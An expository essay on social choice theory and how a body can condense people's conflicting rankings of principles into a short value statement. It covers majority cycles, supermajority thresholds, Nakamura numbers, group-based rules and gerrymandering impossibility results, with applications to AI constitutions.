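# Condensing conflicting rankings into a few principles: what social choice theory rules out and what it allows

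## What is being condensed, and into what

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate judgements into one collective decision. In the textbook case, an election, voters rank candidates and a rule turns the rankings into a winner. The same mathematics applies when people rank values and somebody has to write a short statement of principles for all of them. Hospitals, professional associations, public agencies and companies that build AI systems publish such statements.

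Suppose a public body needs a statement of the principles its staff will follow when handling records about the people it serves. It asks 100 people to rank the candidate principles by importance. The statement has room for only a few lines, so most of what they expressed has to be left out. Social choice theory helps the body work out how much can be kept.

### The vocabulary

A *principle* is one of the options that people rank, such as safety, honesty or privacy, and *m* is the number of principles. Each person ranks all *m* principles without ties. Each ranking is transitive, so someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The *profile* is the collection of everyone's rankings.

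The usual first step is to compare principles two at a time. The *pairwise support* for A over B is the share of people who rank A above B. If it is 67%, the support for B over A is 33%. With *m* principles there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so three principles make 3 pairs and ten make 45. The *majority relation* records which principle in each pair is ranked higher by more than half of the people. A *strong majority* is a pairwise support above a stated threshold *q* greater than one half, such as 60%.

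Reducing rankings to pairwise counts already loses information. If 50 people rank safety, honesty, privacy and the other 50 rank privacy, honesty, safety, every pairwise support is exactly one half. The supports are the same if 50 people rank honesty, privacy, safety and the other 50 rank safety, privacy, honesty. Yet nobody puts honesty first in the first case, while half the people do in the second.

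A *summary ordering* is one ranking of the principles meant to stand for the whole profile. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns any profile into a summary ordering or a list. The *value statement* is the short text that the body publishes. Most of the literature applies these ideas to preferences between candidates or policies, but the mathematics does not depend on what is being ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Arrow's theorem, the field's best-known impossibility result, also applies to conflicting rankings of values.

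### Three majorities in a circle

Let the body's 100 people rank three principles as follows.

| People | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| 35 | safety, honesty, privacy |
| 33 | honesty, privacy, safety |
| 32 | privacy, safety, honesty |

Of the 100 people, 67 rank safety above honesty (the 35 who put safety first and the 32 who put privacy first), 68 rank honesty above privacy (the 35 who put safety first and the 33 who put honesty first), and 65 rank privacy above safety (the 33 who put honesty first and the 32 who put privacy first). All three still count as strong majorities at a threshold of 60%.

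No ordering of the three principles respects all of these preferences. An ordering that puts safety above honesty and honesty above privacy must also put safety above privacy, but 65 people want privacy above safety. There are only six ways to order three principles, so a reader can check them all.

| Summary ordering | Majorities it overrides |
|---|---|
| safety, honesty, privacy | privacy over safety (65) |
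| honesty, privacy, safety | safety over honesty (67) |
| privacy, safety, honesty | honesty over privacy (68) |
| safety, privacy, honesty | honesty over privacy (68), privacy over safety (65) |
| honesty, safety, privacy | safety over honesty (67), privacy over safety (65) |
| privacy, honesty, safety | safety over honesty (67), honesty over privacy (68) |

Majorities that run in a circle like this form a *majority cycle*. Each of the 100 individual rankings is transitive. The cycle arises because the 67, the 68 and the 65 are different sets of people, and each person belongs to exactly two of them.

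The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet published this discovery, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785. Barnett's *The French Connection* gives Condorcet's own example in translation. Of 60 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. Condorcet wrote that this combination "implies contradiction", but he did not think it made majority voting useless. He advised accepting the majorities in order of size and disregarding the weakest ones where they conflict with the rest. In his example, this means dropping the 33-vote majority for A over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A.

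Applied to the 100 people, the advice drops the smallest majority, privacy over safety, and produces the ranking safety, honesty, privacy. This ranking is defensible but fragile, because two people changing their rankings could move privacy from last place to first. If two of the 35 people who start with safety had ranked privacy, safety, honesty instead, 67 people would prefer safety to honesty, 66 honesty to privacy, and 67 privacy to safety. The smallest majority would then be honesty over privacy, and dropping it would produce privacy, safety, honesty.

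The reason behind the advice may also not apply here. Condorcet took a cycle as a sign that the voters were uncertain, and he wanted the result most likely to be correct. On that view, a majority of 68 is better evidence than a majority of 65. It is much less clear that safety, honesty and privacy have a correct ranking for the 100 people to be uncertain about. If they don't, the statement overrules the 65 people, and the larger majority is not evidence that they were mistaken.

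### One ordering, one list, or several orderings

A public body that meets a cycle may not need a single ordering. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused tasks. Rank aggregation produces one ranking of all the options, which for the public body would be a full ordering of the principles. Multiwinner voting produces a representative set of options, which would be an unranked short list of principles. Ranking compression, the subject of the paper, takes the rankings of n people and produces k rankings to represent them, with k usually much smaller than n. This would give the body a small set of different orderings.

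The differences become clear when somebody has to use the statement. Suppose a journalist asks the body for its file on an accident in a care home. Honesty is a reason to release the file, privacy is a reason to withhold it, and an official has to decide by the end of the week.

A **full ordering** settles every conflict between two principles. If the ordering is safety, honesty, privacy, the official can release the file because honesty ranks above privacy. But the ordering doesn't show how large that gap is, so it can't help the official judge whether a small gain in openness justifies a grave breach of privacy. It also doesn't show how many people support each ranking. In the example, 68 people rank honesty above privacy, while only 35 rank safety above privacy.

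A reader can also cut an ordering off after one, two or five places and treat the top part as a short list. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) points out that each of these lists must contain all the shorter ones, which can rule out guarantees that are attainable for each length separately. Suppose half the public ranks safety, privacy, honesty and the other half ranks honesty, privacy, safety. If there is room for one principle, privacy is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. If there is room for two, safety and honesty together give everyone their favourite. No single ordering can produce both lists, because an ordering that starts with privacy must include privacy in its top two.

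**An unranked list.** Suppose the official's statement reads "honesty and privacy", in no particular order. It shows which considerations the body wants staff to weigh, but the two favour opposite decisions in the accident file, so the official needs a further rule. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gives one for AI systems with a "flat" constitution, which is a set of principles without priorities. To choose between two responses, A and B, one counts the principles that favour each, leaving out those that do not apply, and takes the response with the higher count. A tie goes to response A.

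Under this rule the official has one principle on each side, so the outcome depends on which answer is labeled A. All 100 people had expressed a view on honesty against privacy, but the list does not record those views. The rule also gives every listed principle the same weight. Adding "openness" to the list would produce two principles for release and one against, even if the statement's drafters regarded openness as little more than another word for honesty. The official also cannot tell whether a principle missing from the list came last in the ranking or missed the cut by one place.

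People can also judge a list differently from the items in it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared two AI constitutions produced by different methods. Participants showed little preference between the two sets of principles when they judged the principles individually, but they did prefer one constitution as a whole. Factuality mattered most when participants compared whole constitutions, yet they rated it much like other principles when they saw it alone. A body that tests its draft one principle at a time could therefore misjudge how people will receive the finished list.

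**Several orderings.** The body could instead publish two orderings and present them as the two main views among the people it asked. Halpern and colleagues define a requirement for such a set of orderings, which they call pairwise proportionality. If at least t·n/k of the n people rank A above B, then at least t of the k published orderings must too. With 100 people and two orderings, at least one ordering must rank A above B when 50 to 99 people do, and both must when all 100 do.

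The pair "safety, honesty, privacy" and "honesty, privacy, safety" meets this requirement. Safety is above honesty in the first ordering, privacy is above safety in the second, and honesty is above privacy in both. Together, the two orderings include all three majority preferences, which no single ordering can do. Because both orderings rank honesty above privacy, the official releases the file. If the conflict had been between safety and privacy, the orderings would have disagreed, and the official would have had an accurate picture of a divided public but no decision.

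The two orderings also represent people's views only roughly. Both put honesty above privacy, although 32 people do not, and they split evenly between safety and honesty, although people divide 67 to 33. Publishing a third ordering, "privacy, safety, honesty", would show all the views that people hold. But if the official then let the three orderings vote on each conflict, the cycle would return, with safety beating honesty, honesty beating privacy, and privacy beating safety, each by two to one.

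A small set of orderings also cannot always preserve the pairwise supports. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any k of at least 2, and any number of people of at least k + 2, there is a profile for which no k orderings satisfy pairwise proportionality. Their smallest case has four people, two orderings and 24 options. For that number of people and orderings, an exhaustive search found no failure with up to seven options, so the problem may be rare for short menus of principles. A small set of orderings can always preserve two other features, namely how often a principle appears among the top places and the presence of groups who agree on which principles belong at the top. But the published orderings may have to be new ones that no participant submitted. If the body chooses only from the rankings it received, there are profiles for which it cannot preserve any of the three features.

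*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) describes another way to find representative orderings. The method splits people into k groups and gives each group its own ordering, choosing both to minimise the total disagreement between people and their group's ordering. One way to measure disagreement is to count the pairs of principles that a person ranks in the opposite order from their group's ordering. The 100 people make 300 pairwise judgements. The best single ordering (safety, honesty, privacy) contradicts 130 of them. With two orderings the lowest possible total is 64, and with three it is zero. The groups can differ in size, so the body would have to print a headcount beside each ordering. In the approach of Halpern and colleagues, each ordering represents an equal share of the public, and the same ordering may appear more than once.

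### A current case

Developers of AI systems now face the question of what to publish. In a method called constitutional AI, developers train a language model to follow a written set of principles, the constitution, in place of many separate human judgements about harmful answers. An and Du (2026) list the selection of a constitution among 18 open problems in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of work that joins machine learning to voting theory. They ask how a society that disagrees should choose, update and legitimately govern the principles, and observe that any constitution raises the questions of "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers". In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose treating the choice as multiwinner voting, with values as the candidates and the winning subset as the constitution.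 They note that an existing process for drawing up a constitution from public input offers no formal guarantees, and expect the theory of multiwinner voting to help supply them. Those guarantees would bear on whose principles are included, but a subset has no order, so developers would still lack the tie-breakers An and Du ask about when two of the chosen values conflict.

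## How large a majority an ordering can always respect

A public body that cannot respect every majority can still promise to respect the large ones. It would set a threshold before collecting any rankings, and promise that whenever support for one principle over another exceeds the threshold, the published ordering will rank the first above the second. A threshold of 60% fails for the cycle of safety, honesty and privacy, but 66% would have worked because the smallest of the three majorities was 65 out of 100. Since the body does not know the rankings in advance, it needs a threshold that works for every possible set of rankings.

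With *m* principles, some ordering always respects every majority larger than (m−1)/m of the people. This threshold is two thirds for three principles, three quarters for four and nine tenths for ten. Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, trace the idea to two papers from the 1970s. Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, expressed the threshold as a percentage, and the economist Joseph Greenberg expressed it as a number of people in 1979. Greenberg's theorem is about choosing a single option. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, prove the version for complete orderings.

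### Why very large majorities cannot form a cycle

The proof only requires counting dissenters. Suppose 100 people rank four principles, and more than 75 of them rank A above B, more than 75 rank B above C, more than 75 rank C above D, and more than 75 rank D above A. At most 24 people dissent from each majority, so at most 96 dissent from at least one. At least four people therefore agree with all four majorities. Each of them would have to rank A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A, which no transitive ranking allows, so the four majorities cannot occur together.

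The same argument works in general. In a cycle of *l* principles, where *l* is at most *m*, each link has fewer than n/m dissenters among the *n* people. All the links together therefore have fewer than *n* dissenters, so at least one person would have to agree with every link. That person's ranking would be cyclic, which is impossible.

If there are no cycles, at least one principle has no strong majority ranking another principle above it. To build an ordering, the body puts that principle first and repeats the step with the remaining principles.

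Diss and Gori give a second proof, which produces an ordering directly. It uses the Borda count, which gives a principle m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place. Suppose there are six principles and 84 of 100 people rank A above B. Each of the 84 gives A at least one point more than B, and each of the other 16 gives B at most five points more than A, so A finishes at least 84 − 80 = 4 points ahead. With only 83 supporters, A could finish behind, because the other 17 could give B an advantage of 85 points. No other rule that awards points by position guarantees respect for smaller majorities than the Borda count does. Counting only first places doesn't guarantee respect even for unanimous preferences, because two principles that nobody ranks first tie at zero when all 100 people rank one above the other.

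### A profile that reaches the bound

For four principles, the following profile shows that the body cannot lower the threshold and keep the guarantee. Each row after the first is the row above it with the first principle moved to the end.

| People | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| 25 | safety, honesty, privacy, fairness |
| 25 | honesty, privacy, fairness, safety |
| 25 | privacy, fairness, safety, honesty |
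| 25 | fairness, safety, honesty, privacy |

Only the second block ranks honesty above safety, so 75 people rank safety above honesty. Majorities of 75 also rank honesty above privacy, privacy above fairness, and fairness above safety. Any ordering the body publishes overrides at least one of these three-to-one majorities.

This rotated profile works for any number of principles. Bubboloni and Gori show that even if the people do not divide evenly into blocks, every link can still have the support of (m−1)/m of them, rounded down to a whole number.

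Long cycles can occur at higher thresholds than short ones. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, show that a cycle of *l* principles is possible exactly when the required majority is no more than (l−1)/l of the people. If the body has ten principles and requires 80 people out of 100, any cycle must include at least five principles. Checking only triples of principles would miss such a cycle, although it is enough to find one under simple majority when there are no ties.

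### Nakamura's theorem

Kenjiro Nakamura's theorem of 1979 extends the result to rules that do not count all people equally. A coalition is *winning* if the summary ordering must put A above B whenever all the coalition's members do. If the body requires 76 of 100 people, the winning coalitions are all the sets of 76 or more. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions such that no person belongs to all of them. An option is *unbeaten* if no winning coalition ranks another option above it. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2010) states Nakamura's result that a rule leaves at least one unbeaten option for every profile if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

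A cycle cannot occur when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. Each link of a cycle needs a winning coalition behind it, and with so few links those coalitions share a member, who would have to hold a cyclic ranking. A cycle can occur when there are as many options as the Nakamura number. We can arrange the options in a circle and assign each link one of the winning coalitions that together have no common member. Everyone is missing from at least one coalition, so each person can break the circle at that coalition's link and hold an ordinary ranking. Every link still has a winning coalition behind it, so the collective ranking is cyclic.

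*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives a formula for the smallest number of winning coalitions with no common member when a rule requires a fixed number of equal votes. It is the number of people divided by the number who may dissent, rounded up. Each winning coalition can leave out at most the permitted number of dissenters, and the coalitions have no common member only if each person is left out of at least one of them. With five people and a majority of three, two may dissent, and 5/2 rounds up to 3. Any two majorities overlap, but the three coalitions {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,2,4,5} have no common member.

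| Votes required out of 100 | Dissenters allowed | Nakamura number | Most principles with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| 66 | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| 76 | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| 83 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| 84 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 91 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 |

A body with six principles therefore needs 84 people in favour, and one with ten needs 91. Raising the requirement from 51 to 66 does not increase the number of principles that are safe from cycles. A two-thirds rule keeps at most three principles safe.

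Small bodies have fewer majority sizes to choose from. Suppose a council of five organisations agrees to respect majorities of four to one. One organisation may dissent, so the Nakamura number is 5. No cycle can arise among four principles, but one can among five, and only requiring unanimity rules it out.

Such a cycle is very unlikely, however. It requires each organisation to be the only dissenter on exactly one link, which happens only if the five rankings are the five rotations of a single circular order. If every organisation ranked at random, this would happen about once in 8.6 million profiles. Organisations do not rank at random, but a council that finds a four-out-of-five threshold convenient may reasonably accept the risk, provided it decides in advance what to do if a cycle appears.

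Simulations by Diss and Gori also suggest that the bound is higher than most profiles require. For 50 people and three options, only majorities of 34 or more can be respected in every profile. But in a million random draws, the Borda ordering respected all majorities of 30 or more in 98.3% of profiles when every division of the people among the six rankings was equally likely. When each person picked a ranking independently at random, the figure rounded to 100%. The second result is weaker evidence, because under that assumption only about one pair of options in five produces a majority of 30 or more. Real opinions may be more or less orderly than in either model, and under certain assumptions about how they are distributed, an ordering can always respect majorities of 64% or more, however many options there are.

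It is safer for a small council to state the threshold as a number of organisations. With four principles the bound is 75%, but a rule that requires "at least 70%" of five organisations is also safe, because 70% of five is 3.5, so the rule requires four. Diss and Gori correct earlier papers that claimed a percentage threshold must exceed (m−1)/m, where m is the number of options. That is true only if m is two or the number of people is a multiple of m.

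### Avoiding cycles by giving someone a veto

A rule can exclude cycles among any number of principles if one person belongs to every winning coalition. Every link of a cycle would then need that person's agreement, and nobody with a transitive ranking can agree to all of them. Freixas and Kurz define the Nakamura number as infinite in this case. If nobody has such a veto, the Nakamura number is at most the number of people. A council of five without vetoes therefore cannot exclude cycles among five principles, however it defines its winning coalitions.

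The drawback of a veto is that one person can block what everyone else wants, and a unanimity rule gives everyone a veto. If the person with the veto ranks honesty above safety, the other 99 people cannot bind the body to put safety first. That person is still not a dictator, because they cannot bind the body alone either.

A council can also create a veto without intending to. Suppose one of its five organisations has three votes, the other four have one each, and a decision needs five of the seven votes. The four smaller organisations have only four votes between them, so every winning coalition must include the large one.

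More elaborate rules do not solve the problem. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied all rules that avoid cycles and meet three conditions from Arrow's theorem: the rule accepts any profile, follows unanimous preferences, and compares two options using only people's rankings of those two. When there are more options than people, some individual must be able to veto a minimum number of pairwise decisions, and the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows. This result applies to a council of five ranking ten principles, but not to a public body that consults 100 people about ten principles.

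### When some people cannot compare two principles

So far everyone has ranked every principle. If a questionnaire also lets people answer "cannot say", following a preference that nearly everyone shares and nobody opposes can produce cycles. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) proves this for comparisons between states of the world in which some people may not exist, and a similar result holds when people have incomplete preferences. The theorem uses a condition called "minimal almost weak Pareto", which fixes a number *n* of potential people and puts x above y whenever n−1 of them strictly prefer x and the remaining one does not prefer y. Every social ranking that meets this condition contains a cycle.

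The smallest interesting case of the proof corresponds to three people and six principles, A to F. Each person ranks five of the principles and cannot compare the sixth with the others.

| Person | Ranking | Cannot place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | F |
| 2 | E, F, A, B, C | D |
| 3 | C, D, E, F, A | B |

Preferences can form a cycle even when nobody opposes any of them. For example, two people might rank A above B while nobody ranks B above A, and the same might be true of B over C, C over D, D over E, E over F, and F over A.

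The theorem does not apply to people who rank all the principles without ties. Among them, anyone who does not prefer y to x must prefer x to y, so the condition reduces to unanimity, which cannot produce a cycle. The theorem matters to a body that calculates support only among the people who gave an answer. Each of the six links has 100% support by that calculation, but 67% as a share of all three people. The safe method is to calculate support as a share of everyone, because the proof by counting dissenters still works if "cannot say" counts as dissent. The drawback is that people who cannot say can then block a preference nobody opposes. Sakamoto likewise observes that avoiding the cycle gives a kind of veto to the person who cannot make the comparison.

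### The pairs that strong majorities leave undecided

Respecting strong majorities does not by itself produce a full ordering. In the rotated profile of four principles, a requirement of 76 people removes the cycle because no majority is that large. All 24 possible orderings then meet the requirement, so the body needs another way to choose among them.

Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, show that whenever no one has a veto and the Nakamura number is above 3, there is some coalition that cannot settle a pair, and everyone outside it cannot settle the pair either. If 84 of 100 people must agree, for example, neither 60 people who rank honesty above privacy nor the 40 who rank privacy above honesty can settle the pair.

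An undecided pair is not the same as a tie. Suppose two of the five organisations rank safety first, then honesty, then privacy. Two others rank privacy first, then safety, then honesty, and the last ranks honesty first, then privacy, then safety. Four of the five put safety above honesty, while the other two pairs split three to two. If undecided meant equally important, safety would equal privacy and privacy would equal honesty, so safety would equal honesty, even though four organisations put safety higher. Bubboloni and Gori list the three orderings that respect the four-to-one majority in this case. Privacy comes first in one, second in another and last in the third.

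The council could use its existing statement as the default for the undecided pairs. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, prove that no rule for deciding between two options can at once let a minority block a decision, treat both options equally, and avoid ties when one option has more votes. A default settles the undecided cases by giving up equal treatment, since the favoured option wins without having to reach the threshold.

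With three or more principles, a default can also bring the cycles back. Suppose the council's old statement reads "honesty, privacy, safety". The four-to-one majority puts safety above honesty. If the council takes the other two pairs from the old statement, honesty goes above privacy and privacy above safety, which completes a cycle. The council can avoid this by filling the places one at a time, starting from the top. For each place, it sets aside any remaining principle that a strong majority ranks below another remaining one, then picks whichever of the rest stood highest in the old statement. Honesty cannot come first, because four organisations put safety above it, so privacy does. Safety comes second for the same reason, and honesty comes third.

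A body can also wait until it has seen the rankings, then set the lowest threshold that doesn't create a cycle. Bubboloni and Gori call a rule that always does this a minimal majority rule. For the 100 people who ranked safety, honesty and privacy, that threshold is 66 votes, which gives the same ordering as Condorcet's advice. For the rotated profile it is 76 votes, which leaves every pair undecided.

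Even this flexible rule may need an arbitrary tie-breaker. Bubboloni and Gori prove that a rule can treat all people alike, treat all options alike and always produce a strict ordering only if no whole number from 2 to *m* divides the number of people. For 100 people, no such rule exists even with two principles, since the people may split 50 to 50. For a council of five organisations, such a rule exists with up to four principles but not with five. With five principles, each organisation can hold a different rotation of the same circular order. Moving every principle one step around that circle then gives the same five rankings, held by different organisations. A rule that treats all organisations and all principles alike would have to return an ordering that this move leaves unchanged, but the move changes every strict ordering.

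## What changes when the stakeholders form groups

A public body usually knows how the people it consults rank the principles and also which groups they belong to, such as clinicians, patients or residents of another region. It may want a statement that each group can accept. It could put one principle above another when a strong majority favors doing so in every group, in most groups, or in at least one group. These rules differ in how easily they produce a cycle.

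### A strong majority in every group

Suppose the body has four regional offices and a threshold of 60%, and people in each region divide among the three rankings in the same proportions as the 100 people in the original cycle. Every region then has the same three strong majorities, so requiring a strong majority in all four regions does not remove the cycle. Because every group can contain the same cycle, the lowest threshold that always works is still (m−1)/m.

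Grouping does help in one way, because a single group without a cycle prevents a cycle in the preferences that all the groups share. Every group holds each shared preference, so a shared cycle would have to appear inside every group. If the members of even one group all hold the same ranking, no cycle can occur at any threshold. A very small group can have a similar effect. In a group of four, "more than 60%" means at least three people, and three majorities of that size cannot form a cycle. In a group of two, it means both people, so either can veto a preference that everyone else shares.

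The drawback is that few preferences may pass. If two groups hold opposite rankings, none pass, and the body can publish any ordering.

Developers have used a related test to choose principles for an AI system. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public voted on proposed statements, and software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. The developers kept the statements with the highest "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that agrees. A statement that 90% of one group and 60% of the other accept scores 0.54, and a statement that one group entirely rejects scores zero. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simpler score, the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, which would be 0.6 for the first statement.

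Scores like these cannot produce a cycle, because each statement gets a number and numbers can always be ordered. But the scores measure whether people accept a principle, not whether they rank it above another. As with any unranked list, the official with the accident file cannot use the result to choose between honesty and privacy.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between ambiguity and the two-group score in any of four datasets, though vague statements might be expected to score well because each group can read its own meaning into them. In another dataset, more ambiguous statements drew fewer strong agreements and more slight or neutral responses, while the amount of disagreement changed little.

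### A strong majority in any one group

A rule that respects a strong majority in any one group can fail with only two opposed groups. If all the clinicians rank safety above privacy and all the patients rank privacy above safety, the ordering would have to place each principle above the other. Raising the threshold does not help, because both groups are already unanimous. Since nobody belongs to both groups, the rule's Nakamura number is 2, which makes it unsafe even with two principles. Freixas and Kurz describe a committee where two such coalitions can each change the status quo, so the committee may switch back and forth between two versions of a proposal forever.

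The body might let each group make the final decision only on the pair that concerns it most. Suppose clinicians rank safety above honesty, journalists rank honesty above privacy, and patients rank privacy above safety. Together, these decisions form a cycle, even though no two groups decided the same pair.

### A strong majority in most groups

If the body follows what the majorities in most groups want, each group acts like a single voter, and cycles can return. Suppose there are three unanimous groups, each holding a different one of the three rankings behind the original cycle. Two of the three groups then support each link, so the cycle reappears. Complete agreement within groups prevents cycles under the every-group rule, but not under this one.

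A general version of the rule has two thresholds. The ordering must put A above B if more than a share *p* of the groups each have more than a share *q* of their members in favour. This rule excludes cycles for every number and size of groups only if *p* and *q* are both at least (m−1)/m. If *q* is lower, we can divide the members of each group equally among the same *m* rotated rankings, and every group will support the whole cycle. If *p* is lower, we can produce a cycle by making each group unanimous and dividing the groups equally among the *m* rotated rankings.

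When both thresholds are high enough, the earlier argument about dissenters applies twice. It first shows that at least one group has the required majority for every link of the supposed cycle, and then that at least one member of that group agrees with every link, which is impossible if their ranking is transitive.

By the same reasoning, if all the groups use the same internal rule, the Nakamura number of the whole procedure is that of the rule among the groups or that of the rule within each group, whichever is smaller. Game theorists call such a procedure a compound simple game. *Cores and capacities of compound simple games* (Peleg, 1987) gives an exact formula for the Nakamura number of any compound simple game, including those whose groups use different internal rules. The table shows the results for five groups of ten people that all use the same internal rule.

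| Groups required out of 5 | Members required out of 10 | Nakamura number among groups | Nakamura number within groups | Most principles with no risk of a cycle | Fewest people who can settle a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 8 | infinite | 5 | 4 | 40 |

A strict requirement at one level cannot make up for a weak one at the other. For example, requiring support from nine out of ten members of a group achieves little if support from three out of five groups is enough.

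The last column shows a different problem. If six members in each of four groups agree, those 24 people can settle a pair although the other 26 disagree. Large bodies can have this problem even at thresholds that exclude cycles. With three principles, 100 groups of 100 people, and thresholds of two thirds at both levels, a preference passes if 67 people in each of 67 groups hold it, which is 44.9% of everyone. But a preference fails if it is held by everyone in 66 groups and 66 people in each of the other 34, which is 88.4% of everyone.

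### Redrawing the groups

A rule of this kind can also give a different answer when the same people, with the same rankings, form different groups. Suppose nine people prefer honesty to safety by five to four. They form three groups of three, each group votes by majority, and the principle that wins more groups is chosen. If two groups each contain two supporters of safety and one of honesty, and the third contains three supporters of honesty, safety wins two groups to one. If a supporter of safety in the second group then swaps places with a supporter of honesty in the third, honesty wins. Safety wins in 60 of the 280 ways to divide the nine people into three groups of three.

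Social choice theorists call this reversal the referendum paradox or the compound majority paradox. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts its probability at one in eight for three large districts of equal size. This figure comes from treating every division of a district's votes as equally likely, so it does not predict how often the reversal will occur with real groups.

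When groups are equal in size, people still have a limited kind of equality, which *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (2024) calls transitive anonymity. Any person can take any other person's place without changing the result, as long as others also move so that people who shared a group still do. Full anonymity would require the result to stay the same even when two people swap rankings and nobody else moves, but the nine-person example shows that such a swap can change the winner.

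Scores that multiply agreement rates across groups also depend on how the groups are drawn. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 accept one statement, while 65% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 accept another. The first statement leads by 0.54 to 0.52. If software splits group 2 into two halves with the same agreement rates, the second statement leads by 0.42 to 0.32. The order reverses without anyone changing their mind, because the product now counts group 2's agreement rate twice. Scoring each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group avoids this particular reversal, because duplicating a group does not change the minimum.

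### Mori's theorem

*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) proves that, with four or more options, no rule can give the same ordering however the body groups people and also meet three other basic requirements. Gerrymandering means drawing electoral boundaries to influence the result. The theorem allows ties in both the individual rankings and the final ordering, and it requires the rule to work for any finite set of people drawn from an infinite supply. The four axioms are as follows.

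- **Representative consistency.** The body can divide people into groups in any way, use the rule to find an ordering for each group, replace every member's ranking with their group's ordering, and apply the rule again. The result must be the same as applying the rule to the original rankings. A group's ordering therefore counts once for each member.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks A above B, so does the final ordering.
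- **Anonymity.** Only the rankings matter, not who holds them.
- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all principles alike, so if everyone exchanges two principles in their ranking, those principles change places in the final ordering.

The axioms conflict because together they make headcounts irrelevant. Suppose there are just two principles, safety and honesty. Ana puts safety first, Ben puts honesty first and Cleo ranks them equal. Anonymity and neutrality make Ana and Ben's combined ranking a tie. If we group Ana and Ben, they both count as undecided, as Cleo already does, so the overall result is a tie.

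Grouping Ana with Cleo must lead to the same result. If they produced "honesty first", all three people would count as favouring honesty, and honesty would win. If they produced "safety first", two people for safety and one for honesty would have to tie. But grouping one of the two with Ben leaves one person for safety and two undecided people. By assumption, a person for safety wins over an undecided person, so we could convert the undecided people one at a time, and safety would win instead of tying. So Ana and Cleo must tie.

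An undecided person therefore makes anyone they are grouped with undecided too. If 99 people put safety first and one puts honesty first, grouping the dissenter with one of the others produces two undecided people, who can then make everyone else undecided through further grouping. The result is a tie, the same as if people had split 50 to 50.

With three principles, exactly two rules satisfy all four axioms, and Mori calls them rank priority rules. The top rank priority rule gives joint first place to every principle that anybody ranks first. It then removes those principles, gives joint second place to every principle that anybody ranks highest among the rest, and so on. The bottom rank priority rule does the same from the bottom up.

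Neither rule is much use to a public body. For the 100 people in the original cycle, both give a three-way tie. Now suppose 99 people rank safety, honesty, privacy and one ranks honesty, privacy, safety. The top rule puts safety and honesty joint first. The bottom rule puts honesty alone in first place, with privacy and safety joint last because somebody ranks each of them last. Under this rule, one person's ranking is enough to put safety joint last even though the other 99 rank it first.

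With four principles, even these rules depend on the grouping. Mori gives an example for the top rule that corresponds to the following rankings.

| Person | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| 1 | safety, honesty, fairness, privacy |
| 2 | safety, privacy, honesty, fairness |
| 3 | honesty, safety, privacy, fairness |

The top rule, applied directly to the three people's rankings, ties safety and honesty for first place. It ties fairness and privacy for second, because person 1 ranks fairness above privacy and the others do the opposite. If persons 1 and 2 form a group, the group's ordering is safety, then honesty and privacy tied, then fairness. This ordering no longer reflects person 1's preference for fairness over privacy, so combining it with person 3's ranking puts privacy above fairness.

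To eliminate every other rule, Mori considers two people whose rankings are exact opposites. Neutrality and anonymity leave three possible results for four principles: a complete tie, the two middle principles tied above the two outer ones, or the outer two tied above the middle two. Each leads to a grouping in which the final ordering violates weak Pareto.

The result depends on all four axioms, since any three of them can be satisfied together. The Borda count satisfies all but representative consistency, and a rule that always declares a complete tie satisfies all but weak Pareto. If we give up anonymity, we can list people in a fixed order of authority and adopt the ranking of the most senior person present. If we give up neutrality, we can list all the possible orderings in advance and adopt the highest on the list that anybody holds.

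### Measuring how strongly people care

Rankings do not record how much more one person values safety than honesty, and the trouble might come from this missing information. Mori therefore proves a second version for expected-utility preferences. Each person compares lotteries as well as certain outcomes, so their choices reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between options. For example, someone who would accept only a small risk of losing safety for a chance of honesty regards the gap between the two as large.

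With the additional information, the impossibility now holds for as few as three options, and the proof no longer needs infinitely many people. For example, relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, satisfies the other three axioms but not representative consistency.

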